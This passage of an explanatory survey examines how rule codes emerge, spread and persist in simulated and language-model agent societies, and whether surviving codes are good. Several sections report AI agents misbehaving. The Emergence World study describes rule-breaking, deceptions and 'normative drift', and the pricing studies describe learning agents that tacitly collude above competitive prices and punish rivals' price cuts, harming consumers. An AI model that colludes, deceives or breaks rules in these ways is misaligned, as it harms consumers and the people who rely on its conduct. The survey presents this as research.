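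In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of them within 300 time steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error can need millions. However, it tended to conclude wrongly that farmers had no duty to pay the cleaner, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed.

The newcomer also learned rules that didn't exist. By the end, it had adopted 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of its rules were real. Some of the extra rules followed from real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was very dirty and inferred that moving then was forbidden.

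### Why duties disappeared before prohibitions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan next gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer. Three of the original agents knew the rules. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties disappeared even when agents lived for 600.

Newcomers could learn the prohibition from all five of the other agents, but a new cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner. Agents also sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, because they handled uncertainty by choosing again every ten steps which rules to follow, with a better chance of choosing those they thought likelier. Others then saw fewer completed duties and became less sure that the duty existed. A society of software agents could reduce this problem by keeping a written record of duties that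 only a few members perform.

No agent in these experiments looked for ways to cheat. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built in a penalty for breaking any rule an agent believed in, and other agents did not punish violations. The results therefore show how a society can forget a rule its members are willing to follow, but not whether newcomers would keep following a rule after learning they could gain by breaking it.

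### Can a useless rule help a society?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also started three learning agents with no established rules. The agents tried out possible rules, treated one another's behaviour as evidence of what the rules were, and gradually agreed. Some of the resulting rules were useful, such as a duty to clean the river, which emerged in 8 of 13 runs. Many had no function, such as a ban on moving while facing east, which the agents agreed on in 6 of the runs. Once they believed in such a rule, the built-in penalty for breaking it kept them following it.

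Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argue that "silly" rules like this can help a group by showing whether its members enforce rules. Suppose the file-sharing programs also require every message to begin with a fixed greeting, and refuse the next request from any program that leaves it out. If programs cheat in one exchange out of 1,000 but forget the greeting in one out of 20, an observer sees 50 tests of enforcement from missing greetings for every one from cheating. It can therefore learn that enforcement has broken down before a cheat does it serious harm. If enforcement is working, the same evidence gives it a reason to stay after a single bad experience. Frequent minor violations might also slow the erosion that undid Axelrod's metanorms, by giving agents more chances to catch others that had stopped punishing.

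The argument holds only if agents that enforce the silly rule also enforce the important one. Axelrod assumed a similar link between his two kinds of punishment. But a program could refuse requests that lack a greeting, because it loses little by doing so, and still deal with a valuable partner that cheats. The greeting rule would then make enforcement look stronger than it was. Silly rules also create extra work, since every agent has to learn and follow them.

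The rule about facing east could not have provided this benefit in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, because nobody punished agents for breaking it. Observers could learn only that others followed the rule, not what would happen to an agent that broke it.

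## Why do societies end with different codes, and what happens when they meet?

The pointless ban on moving while facing east took hold in only some of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's runs, although every run began with the same kind of agents in the same world. Chance alone can therefore give two societies different rules. Societies can also differ because they started with different agents, because their members meet in different patterns, or because they play different games, like the fishing communities that picked different fruit.

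An experimenter can separate these causes by running a society repeatedly from the same starting conditions. Differences between the runs come from chance, and changing the games, the network or the agents one at a time shows the effect of each. In Morales and colleagues' traffic simulations, chance decided whether cars gave way to the right or to the left. In Flint and colleagues' large populations, the winning word depended on the model and the available words, not on chance. Anagnou and Salge point out that the losing word was sometimes a stable convention too, but populations that started from the same conditions never reached it. A society can therefore have far more stable codes open to it than will ever occur.

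### Measuring diversity

A simple measure of how much codes differ is the chance that two randomly chosen agents follow different rules. Suppose everyone in one town keeps left and everyone in another town of the same size keeps right. The chance is 0% for two agents from the same town and 100% for two from different towns. If each town is split evenly instead, both chances are about 50%. Both cases have equal numbers of left-keepers and right-keepers overall, but only in the first do the towns have different codes.

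Many studies instead count the surviving conventions, which can mislead when one of them has very few followers. In a run shown in the online tutorial *Model 10*, 97 of 100 agents ended with one culture and three with another. The count is two, the same as for an even split, but the largest culture's share is 97% rather than 50%.

The share of rules on which two codes disagree shows how similar they are, not just whether they are identical. In the shorter study by Morales and colleagues, two randomly chosen societies would have had exactly the same code about half the time, but most of the rarer codes differed from the common ones in only one or two rules. For norms that agents express in ordinary language, researchers can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measure the distances between them.

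### Axelrod's model of culture

Lasting differences can arise even among agents that only ever become more alike. Axelrod (1997) showed this in *The Dissemination of Culture* with a model of 100 villages on a ten-by-ten grid. Each village's culture has five features, such as language or style of dress, and each feature has one of ten possible traits, so a culture is a list of five digits. The model repeats two steps:

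1. Pick a village at random, and one of its neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
2. With a probability equal to the share of features on which the two match, the village copies one trait on which they differ.

Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation* gives the example of a village with the culture 82330 and a neighbour with 67730. They match on the last two of five features, so the village has a 40% chance of copying one of the neighbour's other three traits. If it copies the first, it becomes 62330, and the chance of copying again at their next meeting rises to 60%. Villages with no traits in common never influence each other.

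Change stops once every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. In 100 runs, the median number of regions left was three. A single culture covered the whole grid in 14% of runs, and more than six regions survived in 10%. The table shows how the average number of regions varies with the make-up of a culture.

| | 5 traits per feature | 10 traits per feature | 15 traits per feature |
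|---|---|---|---|
| **5 features** | 1.0 | 3.2 | 20.0 |
| **10 features** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **15 features** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The number of regions rises with the number of traits and falls with the number of features, because neighbours need at least one match to begin influencing each other. With five features and ten traits, two random villages have a 41% chance of a match. Increasing the features to 15 raises the chance to 79%, while increasing the traits to 15 instead lowers it to 29%. If the rules of a code spread this way, societies that play many of the same games should be more likely to end up with one code than societies that share only a few.

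Contact over longer distances also reduces diversity. Across the nine kinds of culture in the table, an average of 3.4 regions survived when villages had four neighbours, 2.5 when they had eight and 1.5 when they had twelve.

As the territory grows, the number of regions first rises and then falls. With five features and 15 traits, it peaks at about 23 on a grid of 12 by 12 villages, then falls to about six at 50 by 50 and two at 100 by 100. The border between two regions that still share a feature moves back and forth at random until one region disappears. A large territory takes longer to settle, which probably gives more regions time to disappear.

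Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, rebuilt the model in another simulator and confirmed its main results. They also found that the number of surviving cultures depends on agents having fixed neighbours. With 100 agents, five features and 15 traits, it fell from about 20 to 1.1 when agents could move, and to exactly one when the program paired them at random. The order in which agents acted also mattered. On a 20-by-20 grid, about 16 regions survived when the program picked each agent independently at random, but about nine when every agent acted once per round.

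### How noise undoes the result

Axelrod's regions also depend on perfect copying. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues let villages occasionally change a trait at random. After such a change, two neighbours that had nothing in common may share a trait and can start copying each other. When random changes were rare enough for the grid to settle between them, the society spent most of its time with a single culture, though over long periods one culture replaced another. When changes were frequent, new differences appeared faster than copying could remove them, and no large region lasted.

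The dividing line depends on the size of the society. Among $N$ agents, a random change takes roughly

$$T = N \ln N$$

steps to die out or spread to everyone, where each step is one encounter between neighbours. Disorder sets in when the next change tends to arrive sooner than that. Suppose there is one random change every 10,000 steps. With 100 agents, $T$ is about 460 steps, so the society nearly always settles before the next change. With 10,000 agents, $T$ is about 92,000 steps, so about nine more changes arrive in the meantime. The same error rate therefore leads to uniformity in the small society and disorder in the large one.

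Klemm and colleagues also found that, with noise, the largest region was the same size whether or not agents' copying depended on how similar they were to their neighbours, so Axelrod's central assumption makes no difference to this measure.

Language-model agents choose partly at random and can often contact strangers, so Axelrod's mechanism would not keep their codes different for long. Payoffs might, because an agent in a coordination game loses by being the first in its neighbourhood to switch, whereas Axelrod's villages gain nothing by matching. In the naming games that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran on fixed networks, at least half the groups were using three letters or fewer after about 200 rounds, but most were still using more than one after 400.

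### Agreements that stay local

Vouros studied agents that schedule joint tasks in roles such as worker and boss. These agents can all agree with their partners and still not share a norm, because a norm requires every pair in the same two roles to make the same choice.

Suppose two workers each deal only with their own boss. One pair agrees to meet in the morning, and the other in the evening. Both arrangements work, and neither worker meets anyone who does things differently. Even if the two bosses are connected through other agents, nothing forces the workers' arrangements to match, and the difference does no harm until someone changes partners.

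Vouros left such isolated agents out of his simulations, but complete agreement was still slow in large societies. With 200 agents and an average of four neighbours each, 90% of agents agreed after about 750 rounds. Neither of his two learning methods reliably got the remaining 10% to agree within 1,000 rounds. Many studies of conventions stop at 90%, so they could overlook small groups that keep their own rules.

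### Do copies of one model converge on one code?

An early experiment seemed to show that identical agents develop different cultures. Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, put ten copies of Claude 2.1 in a "cocktail party" for 30 rounds. The agents invited one another to chat, talked until one left, and kept returning to the same partners. In embedding space, conversations between pairs that talked more than five times moved away from the average conversation, while those between other pairs moved towards it.

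The agents diverged in what they talked about, which need not affect how they behave. Lai and colleagues also had pairs of agents play a public goods game in which each could contribute up to $100. Agents contributed $72.50 on average if they hadn't been at the party, $87.80 if they had often talked to their partner there, and $97 if they had been there but never talked to their partner. If each cluster had developed its own norm of cooperation, agents that had never talked to each other should have contributed less than those that often had.

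The party did make agents more resilient. After playing against an agent that gave nothing, agents that hadn't attended cut their contributions from $72.50 to $34, while attendees cut theirs from $100 to about $80 in one group and $87 in another. Lai and colleagues credit trust and social norms. But they report that the conversations were relentlessly positive, so 30 rounds of friendly text in an agent's memory might have been enough to produce the effect.

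Newer work mostly finds that a shared model pushes societies towards the same code. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated a study of how groups choose a principle for distributing income, with language-model agents in place of people. Like most of the human groups, the agents mostly chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off. Individual agents' rankings of the principles ended up closer to their group's choice than people's did. Agents working in Spanish began with more varied preferences than those working in English or Mandarin and kept more of that variety, but they favoured the same principle.

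In *Emergence World*, conduct depended more on the underlying model than on an agent's role. A "risk researcher" agent broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when running on Claude Sonnet and in 3.6% when running on Grok.

Societies made of copies of one model don't always end up alike. Two of Vallinder and Hughes's five Claude societies did not become as generous as the other three. Chance seems to matter most when groups are small and when cooperation depends on how the first few rounds go. A designer who wants societies with different codes would probably do better to use different models than more copies of the same one.

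### When two codes meet

Suppose two societies of programs start interacting, one using message format A and the other format B from the earlier coordination game. Matching on A pays 3, matching on B pays 2 and a mismatch pays nothing, so A is better for an agent that meets A-users more than 40% of the time. Both formats can therefore persist as long as B-users have less than 40% of their meetings with the other society and A-users less than 60%. If the societies mix completely, A takes over if its users make up more than 40% of the combined population.

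An agent could also learn both formats and use whichever its partner prefers. A B-user that did this, with a fifth of its meetings outside its own society, would average 2.2 per meeting instead of 1.6. Learning both is therefore worthwhile if maintaining them lowers its payoff by less than 0.6 per meeting.

But switching can also lead to the loss of a code. Once all B-users can switch, A-users have no reason to learn B. If the other B-users adapt to each partner's habits, and not just to where the partner comes from, a B-user can drop B and earn 3 in every meeting.

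In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six agents committed to a new name joined a naming game in which all 24 agents had agreed on another. The new name completely replaced the old one after 162 meetings, or about 13 per agent. This was a single run of one model. Committed agents also never switch names, whereas members of a real rival society could be persuaded to, so a minority of the same size would have less influence.

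Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people and language-model agents in a game where pairs develop shared ways of describing things. When there were few agents, the group settled on the people's expressions. A moderate share of agents disrupted agreement, and a high share restored it but moved the group towards the agents' expressions. The agents were influential because they started with expressions similar to one another's and changed them little. People at first resisted copying partners they believed were AI, but gradually began to do so. Being slow to change thus helped the agents, as it helps committed minorities, although neither the people nor the agents had settled on a convention before they met.

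Contact can also change how agents treat rules they already follow. *Emergence World* included a town whose agents ran on different models. Some agents that had followed the rules among copies of themselves behaved differently after long contact with other models, a change the study calls "normative drift". The effect differed between models. The town's two Claude agents broke rules in only 3 of 8,168 actions, while agents running on Gemini carried out 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions.

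### Many standards or common rules?

*Societal and technological progress as sewing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues for many local standards. It rejects the assumption that rational agents would eventually agree on one ethics given enough time and information. People still disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need or rewards for effort, yet they live together through courts, negotiation and habits of compromise. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit the standards of the setting they work in. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support, and one system for both would have to be bland enough for the stricter setting. They therefore propose that communities shape the norms of the systems they use, and that users, developers, platforms and regulators share authority over those norms.

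Diversity is also useful because selection needs alternatives. When the public goods game in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment stopped rewarding contributions, the evolved code went from best to worst. A society whose neighbours followed other codes could have copied a better one.

Evidence that diversity improves agents' work is weaker. Lai and colleagues asked agents from their party to write sentences containing seven unrelated words. Pairs from distant parts of the network wrote more varied sentences than single agents, and more of their sentences met the requirements (93% compared with 82%). But pairs that had formed on their own reached 95%, so working in pairs seems to have improved quality more than differences between the partners did.

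The case for common rules is strongest where conflicting codes cause harm. Suppose a car from a town that gives way to the right meets one from a town that gives way to the left. If the first car is on the left, both stop. If it is on the right, both go and they crash, even though each car's rule works at home. A single priority rule for all towns would prevent these crashes, but so would a common rule that visitors follow local custom, which would let each town keep its own priority rule. Visitors would then have to know where they are and what the custom is, so this second solution suits towns with clear borders better than an online market where agents from everywhere meet.

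Leibo and colleagues accept some common rules. They would let the provider of a base model maintain basic safety guardrails, and they expect communities to customise their systems within wider social limits. They also recognise that pluralism often relies on widely shared procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They therefore disagree with supporters of universal standards mostly about how much the common rules should cover and who decides.

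They doubt that anyone can write a neutral minimum, because even abstract principles such as preventing harm carry assumptions from a particular culture. They also think people can't reliably tell their important rules from their silly ones. This is a reason to be careful about making a rule universal, but also about leaving it to local choice, since a community may not know which of its rules its neighbours depend on. Rules about procedure avoid some of this difficulty, because two societies can agree on how to identify an agent, whose rule applies at a border and who settles a dispute, even if they disagree about what is fair.

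## Is a code that survives selection a norm, and is it a good one?

A rule can be stable even if no agent believes that others ought to follow it, and even if it harms people outside the game. Explaining why a code survives therefore does not establish whether agents treat it as binding or whether anyone should want it.

### What a norm requires beyond regular behaviour

Most people brush their teeth every morning, but they would do so whatever others did. Bicchieri uses this example in *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), to show that regular behaviour is not enough for a social norm. Applied to the file-sharing game, her definition makes "send the file" a norm if enough agents meet four conditions:

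- The agent knows that the rule exists and applies to this kind of situation.
- It expects enough of the others to follow the rule.
- It believes that enough others expect the same of it, usually in the sense that it ought to comply. Some agents must also believe that others may punish or reward them.
- It prefers to follow the rule when it holds these beliefs, but not otherwise.

A norm can meet these conditions even if nobody seems to follow it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. They avoided situations that called for reciprocity because they accepted that the norm applied to them. A researcher who counted only acts of reciprocity would have missed the norm.

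Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, not conscious thoughts, so her definition doesn't automatically exclude programs. A program that follows a rule only when it predicts that others will do so meets something like the second condition. But Morales and colleagues' cars have nothing that corresponds to a belief about what other cars think they ought to do.

### Tests that do not assume a human mind

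Anagnou and Salge argue that definitions of norms based on human psychology could exclude norms that machines sustain in other ways. They propose three tests based only on a group's behavior.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does behaviour become more alike across the group? | There is no regularity to explain |
| Does the regularity disappear when agents lose the means to reward or punish one another? | Something else sustains it, unless the same group enforced it in the past |
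| Do similar groups settle on different regularities? | The situation forces the outcome |

Animals that all drink from the only water source in a dry landscape fail the second test. High-frequency traders fail the third because, although they pushed one another to invest in speed, every such market ends in the same race towards the fastest speed possible. Between Chicago and New York, a new cable cut the round trip for messages from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5.

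A drawback of the third test is that it excludes rules that every society adopts. In the traffic simulations, giving way to the right could pass because about half the societies gave way to the left instead. The rule "always give way" where the road was blocked, which every society adopted, would fail. A ban on unprovoked attacks would likewise stop counting as a norm if every society arrived at it, however strictly agents enforced it.

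The tests also cover conventions, which Bicchieri treats separately from norms. Anagnou and Salge count the shared letter in Ashery and colleagues' naming game as a norm, but under Bicchieri's definition it is a convention, because no agent is tempted to use another letter.

### Do language models have norms?

Language models often conform to a majority, but that alone doesn't show that they have norms. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a model that had answered a question correctly often switched to a wrong answer after seeing several other participants give it. The other participants were only lines in the prompt, so they couldn't react to the model. Anagnou and Salge call this an "emulated regularity", meaning that people enforced conformity among themselves and the model learned the result from their writing.

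A study by Bito and colleagues comes closer to Bicchieri's conditions. Models voted on questions with no correct answer after other participants in a meeting had argued for one option. Five of the six models conformed more when others could judge them, for example through a named ballot or a vote that would count in a performance review. This suggests that these models are sensitive to what others expect, but the meeting was again simulated.

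In experiments where agents did interact, researchers usually supplied the goal and the payoffs. Those experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when given these incentives, but not which norms they would form without them. Most also didn't test what happens when agents can no longer affect one another. Anagnou and Salge add that such tests must measure actions, because a model may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

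### Why survival might count in a code's favour

The folk theorem allows a great many stable codes. *Artificial Morality*, an encyclopedia survey of moral programs, therefore concludes that ethics becomes a choice among equilibria, each of which is a feasible norm.

The economist Ken Binmore argues in *Playing Fair* (1994) and later books that people evolved a sense of fairness because it lets them agree on an equilibrium without a fight. In his model, they choose as if they didn't know which role they would have. In the file-sharing game, for example, one stable code gives both programs 3, and another gives one program 4 and the other 1.5. An agent equally likely to have either role expects 2.75 from the unequal code, so it prefers the equal one. Binmore also holds that a moral code has to be an equilibrium, because otherwise it would not last.

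In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier makes the stronger claim that morality consists of the constraints rational agents would accept because each gains by them. The bargain must start from a position in which nobody has gained by making others worse off, which rules out gains from coercion. If a code arose this way and agents kept to it, its survival would be good evidence that it benefited all of them.

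### Danielson's moral programs

Gauthier's model agent is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return, even if they will never meet again. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson tested this idea with programs that played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Philipps explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994) that the programs could read one another's strategies before choosing. The programs met only once, because Danielson regards cooperation for the sake of future gains as selfishness, not morality.

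Danielson found a strategy, the reciprocal cooperator, that does better than Gauthier's. It cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own, so it exploits any partner that cooperates unconditionally. With the file-sharing payoffs, the program on the left earns the following.

| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator |
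|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied that conditional cooperators indirectly support defectors by supporting the unconditional cooperators that defectors exploit. Tit for tat has the same weakness, since unconditional cooperators can spread by drift, and here defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this because an unconditional cooperator earns nothing from them and can't spread.

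The monster therefore protects cooperation. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and argues that no state could treat its vulnerable members this way and remain moral. He also points out that bullies, who are tough with soft opponents but yield to tough ones, do well in Chicken, which has the same order of payoffs as Hawk-Dove.

Danielson's programs show that agents that restrain their selfishness can outperform agents that don't. But selection favors this restraint only towards agents that would otherwise stop cooperating. Gauthier accepted a similar limit to his own theory, which gives no protection to animals or to people who can contribute nothing to others.

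### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Consumers are in a similar position when sellers' programs settle on a code among themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price, the equilibrium if the firms compete only once, was about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92.

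In each period, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices. It remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations, and kept an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the long-run value of charging price $p$ in situation $s$. After earning a profit $\pi$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, it replaced that estimate with

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right],$$

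where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the discount factor. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N},$$

where $\pi$ is now a firm's average profit after learning, $\pi_N$ its competitive profit and $\pi_M$ its profit under monopoly pricing. The gain was between 70% and 90% for two firms, depending on how the programs learned. In the main setting it was 85%, falling to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

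The programs also enforced these prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its own price in response, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first made less profit overall than if it had not.

This code does well on Anagnou and Salge's tests. Programs with no memory, which can't punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Identical programs also settled on different prices in different runs. Under Bicchieri's definition, the code is not a norm, because the programs have no beliefs about what they ought to do.

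It is harmful in either case. Under the study's demand formula, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the firms' combined profit by about 23 per 100 potential customers and lowers consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay, by about 39. Consumers can respond only by buying less.

### How real is the danger?

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their programs learned very slowly. With moderate settings, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Training the programs in advance would help only partly, because each program learned to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers gave them new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

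Language models avoid the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Agents whose prompt also told them not to undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. Agents whose prompt instead told them that lower prices usually sell more set lower prices, but still above the competitive level. In a test from February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents given the first of these prompts achieved an average profit gain of about 43%, roughly half that of Calvano and colleagues' programs, but within 300 periods.

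Fear of a price war explains part of this behaviour. Replacing an agent's notes with a sentence warning about price wars led it to set prices about 0.04 higher. The evidence of enforcement is weaker. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the first prompt cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next period. When agents with different prompts competed, the one whose prompt mentioned selling more earned the higher profit. High prices may therefore partly reflect a failure to compete, in which case firms could undermine them by choosing more aggressive prompts.

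*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies used identical or nearly identical agents. It finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient agent has more to gain from a price cut. When Fish and colleagues told both agents to prefer earlier profits, prices barely changed, but the two agents were still equally patient.

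Real markets may also offer more opportunities to collude. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment in which language models communicated with each other to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement.

### What can survival show?

The pricing code survives because it benefits the firms, but other codes survive without benefiting anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms persist despite being inefficient and widely unpopular. Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but do so because they think others expect it. Each may take the others' compliance as a sign of religious conviction, so a norm can survive even if most of those who follow it want it to end. The unequal shares and rules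 with no function that arise in simulations are further examples.

Also, as Hume argued, no statement about what is the case can by itself establish what ought to be. Someone who argues that a code is good because it survived needs another premise, such as that codes survive only if they benefit everyone and that benefiting everyone is good. The pricing code shows that the first part is false.

Binmore could accept this, because he doesn't claim that evolved fairness is right in any deeper sense. He thinks survival shows only that a code is workable, though many attractive proposals are not. But his theory limits how much fairness can help the weak. If circumstances stay the same for long enough, people's standards of fairness adapt until a "fair" division matches the one the parties would have reached by bargaining.

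A follower of Gauthier could reply that consumers never agreed to the pricing code. The code may also violate his ban on gaining at others' expense, depending on what it is compared with. It leaves consumers worse off than they would be under competition, but better off than if the firms didn't exist.

A code's survival is better evidence that it is good when everyone affected takes part in the game, can refuse to cooperate and is equally likely to be in each role. The junction rule comes close to meeting these conditions, since every simulated car is on the left as often as on the right, but the pricing code does not, because a consumer is never the seller.

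### What an outside check could add

A regulator could set fixed rules that no code may override. For example, it could ban pricing programs from reacting to a rival's last price, since programs without memory set almost competitive prices. But matching a rival's price cut is a normal part of competition, so the ban could keep prices high when a rival's costs fall.

Putting the rule in a language model's prompt is unreliable. Fish and colleagues found that small changes in wording had large effects on prices. When they asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no, so a seller acting in good faith could easily be misled.

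Testing what programs do is more promising. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and these programs leave no trace of one. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain firms' programs and run them in a simulated copy of the market, a test that is impossible with human managers. This could reduce the risk of punishing innocent firms, but the copy would have to be accurate. Authorities would also have to test the competing programs together, because the fall in profits when programs are paired with new ones suggests that a program tested against an unfamiliar one could look nearly competitive.

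Another option is to give those affected a say. The table shows what this would change in Calvano and colleagues' market. It uses their demand formula and gives amounts per 100 potential customers.

| Price | Firms' combined profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, about 1.47 | 45 | 72 | 116 |
| Monopoly, about 1.92 | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The monopoly price is better if only profit counts, but worse if consumers count equally. However, someone has to represent consumers and decide how much weight they get. Consumers alone would favour an even lower price. At a price of 1, they would gain another 46, but the firms would have nothing left to cover their fixed costs.

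Those who speak for the public also can't assume that people want agents to follow human norms. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used two games about dividing money. People thought a language model deciding on someone's behalf should be neither stingy nor too generous, a different standard from the one they applied to humans. They did not object to a model enforcing fairness when it responded to another player's offer.

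Sometimes it is easier to change the game. Anagnou and Salge give the example of financial exchanges, which could end the race for trading speed by processing orders in frequent batches instead of continuously. Traders would have to wait for the next batch, and the exchange would need to know which feature of the market caused the race.

Any fixed check can also become outdated, like the evolved code that still prescribed contributions after the common pool began to lose tokens. Letting a regulator revise the rules reduces this risk but gives firms a reason to try to influence the regulator.
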